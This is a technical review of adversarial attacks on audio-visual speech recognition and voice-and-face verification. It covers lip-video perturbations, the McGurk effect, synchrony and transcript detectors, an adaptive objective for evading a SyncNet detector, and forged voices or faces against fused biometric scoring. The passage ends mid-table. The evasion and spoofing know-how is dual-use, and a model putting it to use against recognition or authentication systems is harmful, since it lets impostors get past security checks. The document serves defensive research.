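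Two more experiments would test these arguments. The first is to attack two fused recognisers, one trained on clean speech and one on noisy speech. If learning to use lips in noise also helps against an attacker, noise training should increase the perturbation needed by more for a fused recogniser than for a sound-only one. The second is to compare target words. If the lips resist false sound, turning "bat" into "fat", which looks different on the lips, should take a larger perturbation than turning it into "mat", which looks almost the same. That difference should shrink when the experimenter blacks out the mouth.

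An easier first trial could start from existing attacks. Shen describes earlier work in which one short snippet of sound, placed before almost any recording, made Whisper end its transcript too early or write nothing at all. Whisper supplies the sound features in Llama-AVSR, Whisper-Flamingo and DoubleHelix. The snippet may not work on them unchanged, since in Llama-AVSR and DoubleHelix a language model decides when the transcript ends. If a retrained snippet cut their transcripts short or left them empty while the speaker's lips plainly kept moving, lip reading would have failed to help even where the video only had to show that someone was still talking.

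## What can an attacker do by altering only the lip video?

An attacker who alters only the lip video leaves the sound intact, and speech recognisers normally rely most on sound. AV-HuBERT transcribes clean TED talks almost as well without the lip video as with it. However, the altered video might make a recogniser get words wrong that it could have transcribed correctly from the sound.

### Fooling a model that has no sound

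Lip-reading models that work from silent video are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In work published in 2022, researchers fooled leading models that recognise single words in BBC clips, and also bypassed well-known defences that transform the video before the model processes it. Such models rely only on the small region around the mouth, but an attacker can still alter many values there. A crop of 96 by 96 pixels at 25 frames a second contains 230,400 values per second, compared with 16,000 for sound sampled at a typical rate.

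The attack worked better when it targeted the model's raw scores instead of its probabilities, probably because of the softmax function. If the correct word has probability p, then p changes with the word's score at the rate p(1 − p). That rate is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so an attack on the probability gets almost no signal from a confident model.

The attacker's goal matters more for models that transcribe whole sentences. An untargeted attack succeeds if any word comes out wrong, while a targeted one has to produce a sentence that the attacker chose. *LipNet* (Assael, Shillingford and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that transcribes short sentences from silent video, such as "place blue at F 9 now". These sentences come from the GRID collection and follow a fixed pattern, described in *Advances and Challenges in Deep Lip Reading* (Oghbaie, Sabaghi and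 colleagues, 2021). With four commands, four colours, four prepositions, 25 letters, ten digits and four adverbs, the pattern allows 64,000 sentences. It probably makes targeted attacks easier, because changing "F" to "S" gives another sentence of the kind the model was trained on.

These models receive no sound, so fooling them shows that an attacker can corrupt what a network extracts from the lips, but not that a recogniser with clean sound would make the same mistake. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) attacks a fused recogniser, but it alters both streams, so it doesn't show whether altering the video alone would be enough.

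### What damaged lip video costs

Most measurements of how bad lip video affects a fused recogniser use ordinary damage, which is not optimised against the recogniser as an adversarial perturbation would be. Covering or blurring the mouth mainly removes evidence. *Audio-visual Multi-channel Integration and Recognition of Overlapped Speech* (2020) covered the lips with square patches and shrank the video in steps from 160 by 160 pixels to 10 by 10. *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2024) painted out the lips during the first or middle third of each word. Delaying the video keeps the evidence but pairs it with the wrong moment in the audio, and swapping in another video supplies good evidence for the wrong words.

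In *Watch or Listen*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested several recognisers on damaged video. They pasted everyday objects such as cups and fruit over the lips for parts of each clip. In a harsher version, they also blurred some frames and added random noise to others. The table gives word error rates in per cent on clips from BBC television. In the noisy condition, they added babble at −5 dB to random stretches of the sound.

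| Recogniser | Clean sound, clean lips | Clean sound, lips covered | Clean sound, covered and blurred or noisy | Noisy sound, lips covered | Noisy sound, covered and blurred or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 4.17 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 17.58 | 17.58 |
| Lips only | – | 48.11 | 69.61 | 48.11 | 69.61 |
| Conformer (fused) | 4.7 | 4.91 | 5.03 | 17.30 | 20.15 |
| V-CAFE (fused) | 4.5 | 4.57 | 4.69 | 12.15 | 14.07 |
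| AV-RelScore (fused) | 4.1 | 4.16 | 4.25 | 11.32 | 13.36 |

With clean sound, even the harsher damage to the lip video adds at most about three errors per thousand words, although it leaves the lips-only model getting most words wrong. This comparison with clean lips is only approximate because the clean-lips figures for Conformer and V-CAFE may come from versions trained differently. The sound-only recogniser still does slightly better than Conformer and V-CAFE, and about as well as AV-RelScore, which Hong and colleagues designed to estimate how reliable each stream is. When the sound is clean, then, even intact lip video adds little, and damaging it does little harm.

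Noise makes the same damage much more costly. Adding blur and visual noise to covered lips raises the fused models' error rates by about 0.1 points when the sound is clean, but by two to three points when it is noisy. Conformer then does worse than the sound-only recogniser. (The paper's text states that every fused model does better there, but its own figures for Conformer contradict this.)

The recognisers in the table had also been trained on damaged video. Hong and colleagues first tested versions of Conformer and V-CAFE that had not. When both the sound and the video were damaged, these versions did worse than the sound-only recogniser at every noise level.

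Delaying the video has a different effect, which depends on how the recogniser combines the two streams. Oghbaie and colleagues describe an experiment that shifted the video against the sound for two recognisers. One joins the sound and lip features for each moment before further processing, so a delay pairs every sound with the wrong mouth shape. The other searches each stream separately as it writes the transcript, and it was less affected by the delay, even without training on delayed video. Separate searches may let the recogniser find the right mouth shape at a different moment, but that wouldn't help against an attacker who changes the shapes themselves.

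### When false lips could do more harm

Altering the lip video has the most influence when the sound is noisy, which is also when lip reading is most useful. Margins like those in the "dog" example show why. Suppose a recogniser is choosing between "bat" and "fat", and the margin for "bat" is 8 from clean sound and 2 from clean lips (the numbers are invented). An attack that shifts the lip margin by 6 lowers it to −4, but the total is still 4, so the recogniser writes "bat". If noise cuts the sound margin to 1, the same attack lowers the total to −3, and the recogniser writes "fat". Without the attack, the total would have been 3 and the recogniser would have written "bat".

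Training can raise that influence too. Doubling the weight on the lips doubles their margin to 4 and the attacker's shift to 12. Even with clean sound, the total is then 8 + 4 − 12 = 0, a tie. Training on noisy speech teaches a recogniser to use the lips, so it might make the recogniser easier to attack through them, unless the recogniser also learns to ignore them when the sound is good.

Experiments with missing video show that a speech recogniser can come to depend heavily on lip video. *On Robustness to Missing Video for Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (Chang, Braga and colleagues, 2023) compares results from several earlier systems. One 2019 recogniser got 26.2% of phonemes (speech sounds) wrong with sound and video, but 71.8% wrong without the video. A model trained only on sound got 35.8% wrong, so learning from video had left the 2019 recogniser unable to make full use of the sound.

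Chang and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in tests with speech and noise at equal energy. A recurrent network had a word error rate of 46.4% when trained on sound alone, and 51.5% when trained on sound and video but tested without video. Hiding the video at random during training, a method called video dropout, reduced the second rate to 48.1%, still worse than training on sound alone. Conformers, a newer type of network, did learn to work without video when trained this way.

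Missing video is relevant here because an attacker who can alter the video without limit could black out the mouth. The worst lip attack is therefore at least as harmful as a blank video. An attacker limited to small changes might do less or more harm than a blank video, since misleading video can harm the model more than missing video.

An attacker who can alter only some frames would probably do more harm by altering a continuous run that covers a whole word than by altering scattered frames. Chang and colleagues note that dropping every second frame does little harm compared with dropping half the video in one block. Neighbouring frames show almost the same mouth shape, so each can substitute for the next.

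The effect of false lip video also depends on the recogniser's design. V-CAFE uses the lips to repair the sound features, so an attack on the video can change what the model takes from clean sound. In Tian and Xu's localisation model, an attack on the sound could likewise change what the model took from clean video. Before it was trained on damaged video, V-CAFE did worse than Conformer in strong noise when both streams were damaged. DoubleHelix should be safer because its damage score depends only on the sound. An attacker who alters only the video can't raise that score, so the model should repair clean sound only slightly.

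Chang and colleagues built a recogniser that goes further. It has a complete sound model with an audio-visual model stacked on top, and each frame passes through the upper model only if video is present:

- **video missing:** output = A(sound)
- **video present:** output = V(A(sound), lips)

If the sound model is trained first and then frozen, a recogniser that loses all its video can do no worse than that model alone. But this guarantee depends on the system recognising that the video is absent. A perturbed frame counts as present, so it goes through the audio-visual model and can affect the transcript.

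The small losses in Hong and colleagues' table are therefore encouraging evidence that a model can tolerate dirty lenses and badly placed microphones, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker. The cooking classifier of Yang, Lin and colleagues gained little from sound, yet failed completely when they attacked the sound. A lip stream that adds almost nothing on clean speech could be just as dangerous. The missing measurement is the word error rate when an attacker optimises the lip perturbation against the full recogniser and leaves the sound clean.

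### The McGurk effect

Mismatched lip video can change the speech people perceive, even when the audio is clear. In the McGurk effect, someone who hears "baa" while watching a person mouth "vaa" may perceive "vaa" or "gaa". The illusion persists even when people know about it, though its strength varies between people and languages.

*A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech* (Guan and Valiant, 2019) estimates how much ordinary English is open to this kind of manipulation. Guan and Valiant dubbed unaltered recordings of a speaker saying one thing over video of the same speaker mouthing something else.

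The first tests used single speech sounds, which ten people labelled. Vowels were hard to change, but lip movements could alter ten of the consonants. A spoken "p" with the lips of "t" was heard as "t" or "k", and a spoken "m" with the lips of the "th" in "this" could be heard as "n". In these cases the sound still limited the error, because "p", "t" and "k" are all voiceless, and "m" and "n" are both nasal. The lips mainly changed where in the mouth the consonant seemed to be made. But the sound didn't always limit the error in this way, since a spoken "b" with the lips of "w" could be heard as "f" or "p", which lack the voicing of "b".

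Next they sampled 200 words from the 10,000 most common in a collection of novels. Of these, 147 contained a consonant that seemed open to the illusion, and the speaker recorded false lip movements for each. Twenty new participants watched half of the 147 words and only listened to the other half, and could play each clip up to three times. The participants got 10.0% of the words wrong from sound alone and 24.8% with the false lips. For 17% of the original 200 words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30%.

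To test sentences, Guan and Valiant chose about 30 short ones from *Little Women* on which they expected the attack to work. They recruited 1,306 people online and excluded 112 who ignored the instructions. Each person saw three original and three altered videos, once each. The error rate rose from 13.4% with the original lips to 32.8% with the false ones. One viewer, for example, heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates."

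That increase applies only to sentences picked for their vulnerability. The video raised the error rate by more than 10% for 23 sentences. Guan and Valiant give this as 11.5% of the 200 they sampled, but elsewhere they put the sample at 300, which would make the share 7.7%. Either figure may be too low, since they tried only sentences that looked promising. But all the videos used one speaker, and the illusion depends on who is speaking.

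The experiments show that even people, who are usually the standard for robustness, can mishear speech when the soundtrack is clear and unaltered. They also give a reason to expect something similar in machines, because listeners who use lip movements to understand speech in noise have to let those movements influence what they hear, and a recogniser trained for the same purpose may do so too. The human results can't show whether it does, so recognisers have to be tested directly.

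The McGurk effect has clear limits as a model of adversarial attacks. Guan and Valiant point out that adversarial examples are close copies of normal inputs, while their McGurk videos are not. The mouth visibly says something different from the audio, so the whole image stream is false. A recogniser could resist these swapped videos and still fail when the pixels change slightly, or the reverse.

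The human illusion also gives an attacker less control. Other viewers heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't hear saints" or "I can't spare sink", so the false lips could disrupt the message but not reliably make people hear a chosen sentence. Even viewers who got an altered sentence right reported an average uncertainty of 42.9%, compared with 19.4% for the original videos. An attacker with access to a recogniser's gradients can instead optimise for a specific sentence and high confidence in it, although clean sound may still make the attack fail.

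## Can a mismatch between lips and sound reveal an attack?

In a genuine recording, the lip movements should match the voice. If an attack disturbs that match, a system could reject the clip even when the attack fools its recogniser. Ma, Petridis and Pantic built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition*, the 2019 study of joint attacks mentioned above.

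### From distances to a confidence score

The detector runs alongside the recogniser and uses SyncNet, an existing network that measures whether speech and lip movements are in time. SyncNet has one encoder for images and one for sound. Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, explain that its training brings the features of lips and sound from the same moment close together and pushes those from different moments apart. The detector then works in five steps:

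1. Take five consecutive video frames, a fifth of a second, and compute their lip features.
2. Compute features for the sound at every offset up to a second earlier or later, and measure the Euclidean distance from the lip features to each.
3. Repeat this along the clip and average the distances, which gives one distance D(k) for each offset k.
4. Compute the confidence C = median D(k) − minimum D(k).
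5. Flag the clip if C is below a threshold.

If one offset fits far better than the rest, the confidence is high. Prajwal and colleagues report that genuine clips of single words had an average distance of 7.0 and a confidence of 6.9, so a typical wrong offset gave a distance of about 14. Dubbed films and live-translated speeches had a distance of 12.6 and a confidence of only 0.9, because no offset fitted much better than any other.

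Since the score uses the best offset, a constant delay hardly affects it. In *KeyFace* (2025), delays of up to about 400 milliseconds left SyncNet's confidence unchanged. The score therefore measures whether the lips match the sound at some offset, and is a poor measure of whether they are in time.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well such a score separates attacked clips from clean ones. A detector flags clips whose confidence falls below a threshold, so raising the threshold flags more clips of both kinds. The curve plots the share of attacked clips flagged against the share of clean clips flagged as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random attacked clip has lower confidence than a random clean one. The AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

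### Results on words and commands

Ma, Petridis and Pantic first attacked a single-word recogniser trained on LRW, a collection of 1.16-second clips from BBC programmes. It got 97.20% of clean clips right. They used two white-box attacks, FGSM and the basic iterative method, which is a close relative of PGD. Sound budgets are on a scale that runs to 32,768. An image budget of 16 changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels, and a budget of 4 by at most one.

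| Attack | Sound budget | Image budget | Recogniser's accuracy | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1,024 | 16 | 10.40% | 0.99 |
| | 1,024 | 4 | 15.20% | 0.98 |
| | 256 | 16 | 32.80% | 0.90 |
| | 256 | 4 | 38.27% | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 1,024 | 16 | 0.00% | 0.90 |
| | 1,024 | 4 | 0.07% | 0.78 |
| | 256 | 16 | 0.00% | 0.84 |
| | 256 | 4 | 0.07% | 0.77 |

Among the one-step attacks, the most damaging were also the easiest to detect. The iterative attacks did more damage and were harder to detect at every budget. They use their perturbation more efficiently. At the largest budgets, they changed the images only about half as much as the one-step attacks did, measured by Euclidean length. (The recogniser's accuracy under the iterative attacks is given as up to 7% in the paper's text but 0.07% in its table.)

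These iterative attacks were also short. With the smallest image budget, they ran for five steps of 64 units each, so no sound sample moved by more than 320, even when the sound budget was 1,024. A longer attack with a smaller budget could probably find a quieter perturbation that is even harder to detect.

For GRID, the collection of six-word commands, the researchers adapted a method from *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) that makes a speech recogniser write a phrase the attacker chooses. They tried ten target commands, such as "bin blue at a zero please". They counted an attack as a full success if the recogniser wrote the whole command, and as a partial success if the word error rate against the command was at most 50%.

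| Sound budget | Image budget | Partial success | AUC | Full success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 100% | 0.84 | 77% | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 99% | 0.79 | 66% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 8 | 67% | 0.83 | 8% | 0.87 |
| 256 | 4 | 42% | 0.74 | 2% | 0.83 |

Forcing the model to output the exact command took larger perturbations, which made the attack easier to detect. Partial success is easy to achieve, since two random GRID commands share about one word.

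All of these attacks altered both streams, so nobody knows how well the detector catches a single-stream attack. In the one-step attacks, with the sound budget at 1,024, cutting the image budget from 16 to 4 lowered the AUC only from 0.99 to 0.98. With the image budget at 16, cutting the sound budget from 1,024 to 256 lowered it from 0.99 to 0.90. The detector seems to respond mainly to the altered sound, so it could probably still detect a loud one-step attack on the sound alone but might miss an attack on the lips alone.

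### One genuine alarm in 300

A detector that separates attacked clips from clean ones fairly well can still be useless if attacks are rare. For example, suppose a detector flags 77% of attacked clips and 23% of clean ones, and attackers alter one clip in every 1,000. Out of 100,000 clips, it would flag 77 of the 100 attacked ones and 22,977 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 300 would be genuine.

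An AUC of 0.77 doesn't imply exactly these rates. If the scores of clean and attacked clips follow bell curves of equal width, that AUC corresponds to about 70% detection with 30% false alarms, so the example slightly overstates the detector's performance. Even with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, roughly the level reached against the strongest one-step attack, only one alarm in 54 would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine at 77% detection, the detector could flag no more than about one clean clip in 1,300.

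An attacker can also try several times. If each attempt independently has a 23% chance of escaping detection, at least one of five attempts will escape 73% of the time.

SyncNet's score has other weaknesses that could cause false alarms. *Audio-Visual Speech Representation Expert for Enhanced Talking Face Video Generation and Evaluation* (2024) reports that the score changes with small shifts of the face and with the width of the margin around it. *KeyFace* found that the score changed greatly when the image was rotated by 20 degrees or more. In *VoiceCraft-Dub* (2025), the correlation between SyncNet's distance and five people's ratings of lip synchronisation was only 0.36.

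### Does an attack disturb synchrony at all?

The detector is based on the assumption that a perturbation weakens the relation between lips and sound. But the quietest perturbation in the LRW tests, 31 dB below the speech, leaves every syllable in place, so the lips still match the words a listener hears. The perturbation lowers SyncNet's confidence by changing its features, and ordinary noise might do the same.

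Ma, Petridis and Pantic do not report a control test with random noise of the same size as the attack, so we can't tell whether the detector responds to the attack's adversarial structure or to any added noise. If it responds to noise in general, it will also flag unattacked speech from noisy rooms, where an audio-visual recogniser is most useful.

### Adding the score to the attack

Ma, Petridis and Pantic's attacks targeted only the recogniser. An adaptive attacker would target the detector as well. For a sound-only attack, one way is to choose δₐ to

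minimise L(F(a + δₐ, v), z) + λ · ‖S(a + δₐ) − S(a)‖², subject to ‖δₐ‖ ≤ εₐ.

Here z is the false sentence, S is SyncNet's sound encoder, and λ sets the importance of avoiding detection. The first term pushes the recogniser towards z. The second keeps SyncNet's sound features close to those of the clean recording. Because the lips are unchanged, the distances and the resulting confidence also stay close to their clean values. The attacker doesn't have to make the clip look more synchronised than it was. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends matching features in this way to evade a classifier and a detector together.

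The two terms may conflict, in which case the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Nobody appears to have tested how much larger it must be on this detector. The misalignment attack of Zhang and colleagues instead pushes sound and image features apart, which might make it easier for a mismatch detector to catch.

The defence that inspired Ma, Petridis and Pantic was later broken. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) detects attacks on sound-only recognisers by transcribing the first part of a recording separately and checking that the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. The paper reported that this check resisted adaptive attacks, but *On Adaptive Attacks* fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time by optimising the perturbation for the full recording and several opening parts together. The median size of the perturbation,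 measured by its largest change to any sample, rose only from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

Optimisation can also produce high synchrony scores. Prajwal and colleagues built Wav2Lip, which repaints a speaker's mouth to match new speech, and trained it to score well on their own synchronisation network. On the LRW dataset, its videos had a higher average SyncNet confidence than genuine ones, 7.49 against 6.93, even though SyncNet was a different network trained on different data. However, repainting a mouth allows much larger changes than an adversarial perturbation does.

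*DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) tested a defended sound-only recogniser against an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the system and no limit on the perturbation. Attacks still succeeded, but 355 listeners could easily tell the attacked recordings from clean ones. A similar test of the synchrony detector would measure how much louder a sound perturbation must be to fool both the recogniser and SyncNet.

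### Comparing transcripts

An attack has to change the words even if it leaves the lips and sound in sync, so a more direct check is to transcribe each separately and compare the transcripts. *Lost in Translation* (Bohacek and Farid, 2024) used this check to expose videos in which someone had altered the mouth to fit false speech, and found significantly larger mismatches than in authentic videos.

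Koutlis and Papadopoulos (2024), in *DiMoDif*, tested a simple way to compare a transcript of the lip movements with a transcript of the sound. They counted the edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the combined length of the two, and flagged clips above a threshold. The AUC was 0.933 on FakeAVCeleb, where the fakes are manipulated from start to finish. It was 0.778 on LAV-DF and 0.628 on AV-Deepfake1M, where forgers changed only short passages.

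An attack on a recogniser might change just one word. If a lip reader gets a quarter of words wrong, its transcript of a genuine 20-word sentence contains about five errors. Changing one word in the recogniser's transcript adds at most one more disagreement, and perhaps none if the false word looks the same on the lips as the real one, as "mat" and "bat" do.

The check should compare the lip transcript with the fused recogniser's output, rather than with the output of a separate sound-only recogniser. If an attack fools the fused recogniser but not the sound-only one, the lip and sound-only transcripts will agree on the true sentence, and the false output will pass without an alarm. An attacker limited to the sound can't change the lip transcript, and so has to pick a false sentence that fits the lip movements or stays within the check's threshold. This is an advantage over the synchrony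 score, which a sound-only attacker can influence directly.

The lip reader has to be a separate model for this to work. Koutlis and Papadopoulos point out that a fused encoder can use one stream to fill in information missing from the other, which hides the mismatch.

A narrower check might catch single words. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* looks for words with an m, b or p sound where the mouth has the wrong shape. The same check on a recogniser's output would flag "bat" if the speaker had said "fat", because the lips didn't close, but would miss "mat" if the speaker had said "bat". No one seems to have tested any of these transcript checks on adversarial perturbations.

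### What forged videos add

Most recent work on mismatches concerns forgeries rather than adversarial attacks. When a forger replaces the speech in a video, the lips no longer match the sound. An adversarial perturbation, however, leaves the original speech in place, so the lips still match the sound and only the recogniser's output is wrong.

The forgery most like an attack on one stream replaces the sound and leaves the video alone. In *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech-Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization*, Zong, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for such forgeries on clips of TED talks. The detector compares lip and sound features moment by moment, and it flagged about 96% of the altered clips and three of 320 genuine ones. If one clip in 1,000 were forged, only about one alarm in 11 would be correct at those rates, although three false alarms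 are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. A version that summarised each stream before comparing them flagged only about 6% of the altered clips, so the evidence of forgery lies in brief mismatches.

Zong and colleagues' reproduction of SyncNet flagged 79% of the clips with replaced sound, but also 74% of the genuine ones. Prajwal and colleagues' scores for dubbed and matching speech suggest that SyncNet can do much better, so the short clips or the threshold may explain the poor result. It still shows how badly a synchrony check can perform in unsuitable conditions. Zong and colleagues' own detector also did worse on forgeries from a mouth-repainting tool absent from its training, flagging 82.8% of them.

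Koutlis and Papadopoulos got their worst results on FakeAVCeleb when only the voice was fake. Their transcript distance had an AUC of 0.656. Their trained detector had an AUC of 0.516, compared with an average of 0.999 on videos with altered images. This may be because a cloned voice can speak the same words as the original, leaving no difference in the words.

High scores on forgery benchmarks don't prove that a detector compares lips with sound. *A Multi-Stream Fusion Approach with One-Class Learning for Audio-Visual Deepfake Detection* (2024) found that several detectors did little better than guessing on videos that were merely out of sync. In *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning* (2024), Boldisor, Smeu and colleagues found that the fakes in two widely used datasets begin with a very brief silence, which a detector can use to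 identify them without looking at the lips.

Some newer detectors combine several cues. *SAVe* (2026) uses AV-HuBERT features to measure alignment and also looks for visual traces of editing around the face and mouth. The visual search would not help against a sound-only attack, which leaves every pixel unchanged.

### After the alarm

A correct alarm doesn't recover what the speaker said. The system can discard the clip or ask the speaker to repeat it, but a low synchrony score doesn't show which stream is false. If the designers assume that the sound is false, the system can fall back on lip reading, but it will then make more errors on clean clips that it wrongly flags. The recogniser imagined earlier has a word error rate of 2% on clean speech and 25% from lips alone. If 23% of clean clips raise a false alarm and the system transcribes those from the lips, its average error rate on clean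 speech rises from 2% to about 7%.

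## Can an altered voice or face alone defeat person recognition?

Systems that use a voice and a face together perform three tasks. In verification, the system checks whether someone is the person they claim to be, as when a customer logs in to a bank account. In identification, it picks the person's name from a list of enrolled people. In active speaker detection, it decides which of the visible people is talking, without identifying them.

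*MDD* (2025), a study of attacks on voice verification, describes the usual two stages of verification. A network first turns the enrolment recording and the new recording each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The system then accepts the claimed identity if the similarity score between the two embeddings passes a threshold. Face verification works the same way. A higher threshold lets in fewer impostors (false acceptances) but turns away more genuine users (false rejections). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

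If an impersonator forges or perturbs only one stream, such as the voice, the camera still shows the impersonator's own face, which is evidence against the claimed identity. If an attacker spoils one of a genuine user's streams to lock them out, the other stream is still evidence for the user's claim. Identification gives an attacker more ways to succeed, because someone who only wants to avoid recognition needs just one other name on the list to score higher.

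### Forgeries and perturbations

An impostor can spoof a voice by playing a recording, synthesising speech or converting their own speech into the victim's voice, and can spoof a face by animating a photograph or swapping the victim's face into a video. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) lists adversarial attacks as a kind of spoofing too. Good forgeries imitate the victim well enough to fool people, but an adversarial perturbation can move the embedding towards the victim's even if the impostor still sounds like themselves. A forger needs samples of the victim's voice or face but no access to the model, whereas the best perturbations require the model's gradients.

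A defence against forgeries may miss perturbations. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) puts a synthetic-speech detector in front of several voice-verification networks. The detector's equal error rate was 0.16% on data like its training data, but it did worse on unfamiliar datasets. It detects signs of synthesis, which a slightly perturbed live voice may not have.

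Perturbing the audio can defeat systems that use only the voice. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes one attack that raised the false acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%. In another study it covers, iterative attacks cut accuracy to nearly zero by changing each sound sample by at most 0.001. If samples run from −1 to 1, that is 60 decibels below the loudest possible signal. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents a universal perturbation that made an identification system name whichever of 109 speakers the attacker chose more than 90% of the time. Gradient attacks are still the standard test, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) uses projected gradient descent (PGD) and the momentum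 method as its two strong attacks.

The best figures for forgeries come from Korshunov, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes*. They swapped the faces and voices of 60 pairs of similar-looking people and tested the forgeries on a face-only and a voice-only verifier. With each threshold set on genuine recordings and then kept fixed, the face verifier accepted 0.0% of ordinary impostors and the voice verifier 0.3%.

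| Forgery | Accepted as the victim |
|---|---|
| Swapped face, five variants | 95.2–97.4% of frames |
| Voice, HiFiVC | 0.0% |
| Voice, DiffVC | 8.1% |
| Voice, FreeVC, not tuned | 15.4% |
| Voice, YourTTS | 27.4% |
| Voice, FreeVC, tuned to the recordings | 94.2% |

Voice cloning without tuning mostly failed on these recordings, which people had made on phones and tablets in an office. On cleaner recordings of other speakers, YourTTS succeeded 80.1% of the time. These tools date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of what newer ones can do.

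### Rules for combining the scores

Many systems verify the voice and face separately and then combine the scores, which is called late fusion. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) describes the common methods, in which the system puts the scores on the same scale and then takes their mean, maximum or minimum, or uses likelihood ratios.

Suppose a system scores face and voice from 0 to 1 and accepts anyone whose average is at least 0.6 (the numbers are invented). If an impostor's own face scores 0.3 against the victim's and a forged voice scores 1.0, the average is 0.65 and the system accepts the impostor. The face still limits the attack, because an impostor with a face score of f needs a voice score of at least 1.2 − f. If f is below 0.2, the required voice score is above the maximum of 1, so no forged voice is good enough.

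The table compares this rule with two others, and adds a genuine user whose voice an attacker has spoiled.

| Rule | Impostor: face 0.3, forged voice 1.0 | Genuine user: face 0.9, spoiled voice 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average at least 0.6 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Both scores at least 0.6 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Either score at least 0.6 | Accepted | Accepted |

Requiring both scores to pass blocks the impersonation but lets an attacker lock users out by corrupting either stream. Accepting a pass on either score prevents that lockout but allows the impersonation. Averaging the scores fails in both cases here, though it would tolerate a milder attack of either kind.

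Giving the face more weight would correct both cases, but it would make a forged face more dangerous. No rule that uses only the two scores can stop every attack. A face score of 0.3 with a voice score of 1.0 could come from an impostor with a forged voice or from the genuine user with a spoiled face image. The rule has to accept both people or reject both, so the designer must decide which error is worse or find other evidence.

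Likelihood-ratio fusion estimates how much more often genuine users get a given voice or face score than impostors do, then multiplies the ratios for the two scores. Suppose a voice score of 1.0 is 1,000 times as common among genuine users, and a face score of 0.3 is 50 times as common among impostors. The product is 1,000/50, or 20 to 1 in favour of the claimed identity. This estimate is sound if impostors use their own voices, but once they can forge voices, a score of 1.0 is no longer rare among them and the ratio of 1,000 is far too high. The more accurate the voice verifier was on ordinary impostors, the larger this error can be.

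Some systems adjust the weights they give to voice and face to suit the recording. Sanderson and Paliwal (2004), in *Identity Verification Using Speech and Face Information*, compared adaptive and fixed methods on clean and noisy audio. A rule that gives the voice less weight in noise does not protect against a forged voice in a quiet recording.

Requiring both the face and the voice to match also means rejecting some genuine users when nobody attacks. *Two-step Authentication* (2026) describes a system that checks the face and then the voice. Its face step is right 95.1% of the time, and its voice step has an equal error rate of about 3.5%. If the errors are independent, about 8% of genuine users would fail at least one step.

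### Does an impostor need to forge both?

*Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* found that false acceptances rose sharply when an impostor forged either the face or the fingerprint in a system that checks both. Researchers in biometrics had long assumed that an impostor would have to forge every trait a system checks. Most tests of this assumption used faces and fingerprints.

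Some early results rested on the pessimistic assumption that forgeries are perfect, meaning that their scores follow the same distribution as genuine ones. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012) point this out in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues (2011) proposed testing fused systems against less perfect forgeries as well. For faces and voices, however, the assumption has become more realistic. Korshunov and colleagues' tuned voices scored very close to genuine users.

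*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) found that systems combining several traits generally withstood forgeries better than systems using one, but not always. As with the event classifiers, a system that combines face and fingerprint may withstand a forged fingerprint better than a fingerprint-only system but still do worse than a face-only one.

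*Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016) found that forging the more accurate trait, the fingerprint, brought impostors' scores closer to those of genuine users than forging the face did. Similarly, attacks on event classifiers usually do most damage through the stream the model relies on. Rules designed to resist forgeries made more errors than standard rules when there was no attack. Keeping false rejections low under these rules meant accepting more impostors, which could even make the system less secure against forgeries. With real forged faces and fingerprints, multiplying the two scores gave the lowest overall rate of false acceptance.

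### Fused voice and face

The closest test of one forged stream on a voice-and-face system is *Impostures of Talking Face Systems Using Automatic Face Animation* (Verdet and Hennebert, 2008), which animated a still picture of each of 430 users so that the head and lips moved in time with a given speech recording. These forgeries caused many more false acceptances than the usual test, in which a random person claims to be someone else. *Some results from the biosecure talking face evaluation campaign*, which tested systems from four laboratories against several deliberate forgeries, also concluded that such forgeries were a real threat.

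In *Audio-Visual Identity Verification and Robustness to Imposture*, Karam, Mokbel and colleagues (2009) report separate error rates for voice, face and the two combined. Their combined system added the voice and face scores, using weights that minimised the equal error rate on training data. For the attacks, they converted the impostor's voice to resemble the victim's and animated a photograph of the victim. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for two groups of speakers, each with 234 genuine attempts and 312 impostor attempts.

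| System | Ordinary impostors | Forgeries | What the impostor forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 4.38 and 4.22 | 10.6 and 12.1 | Voice |
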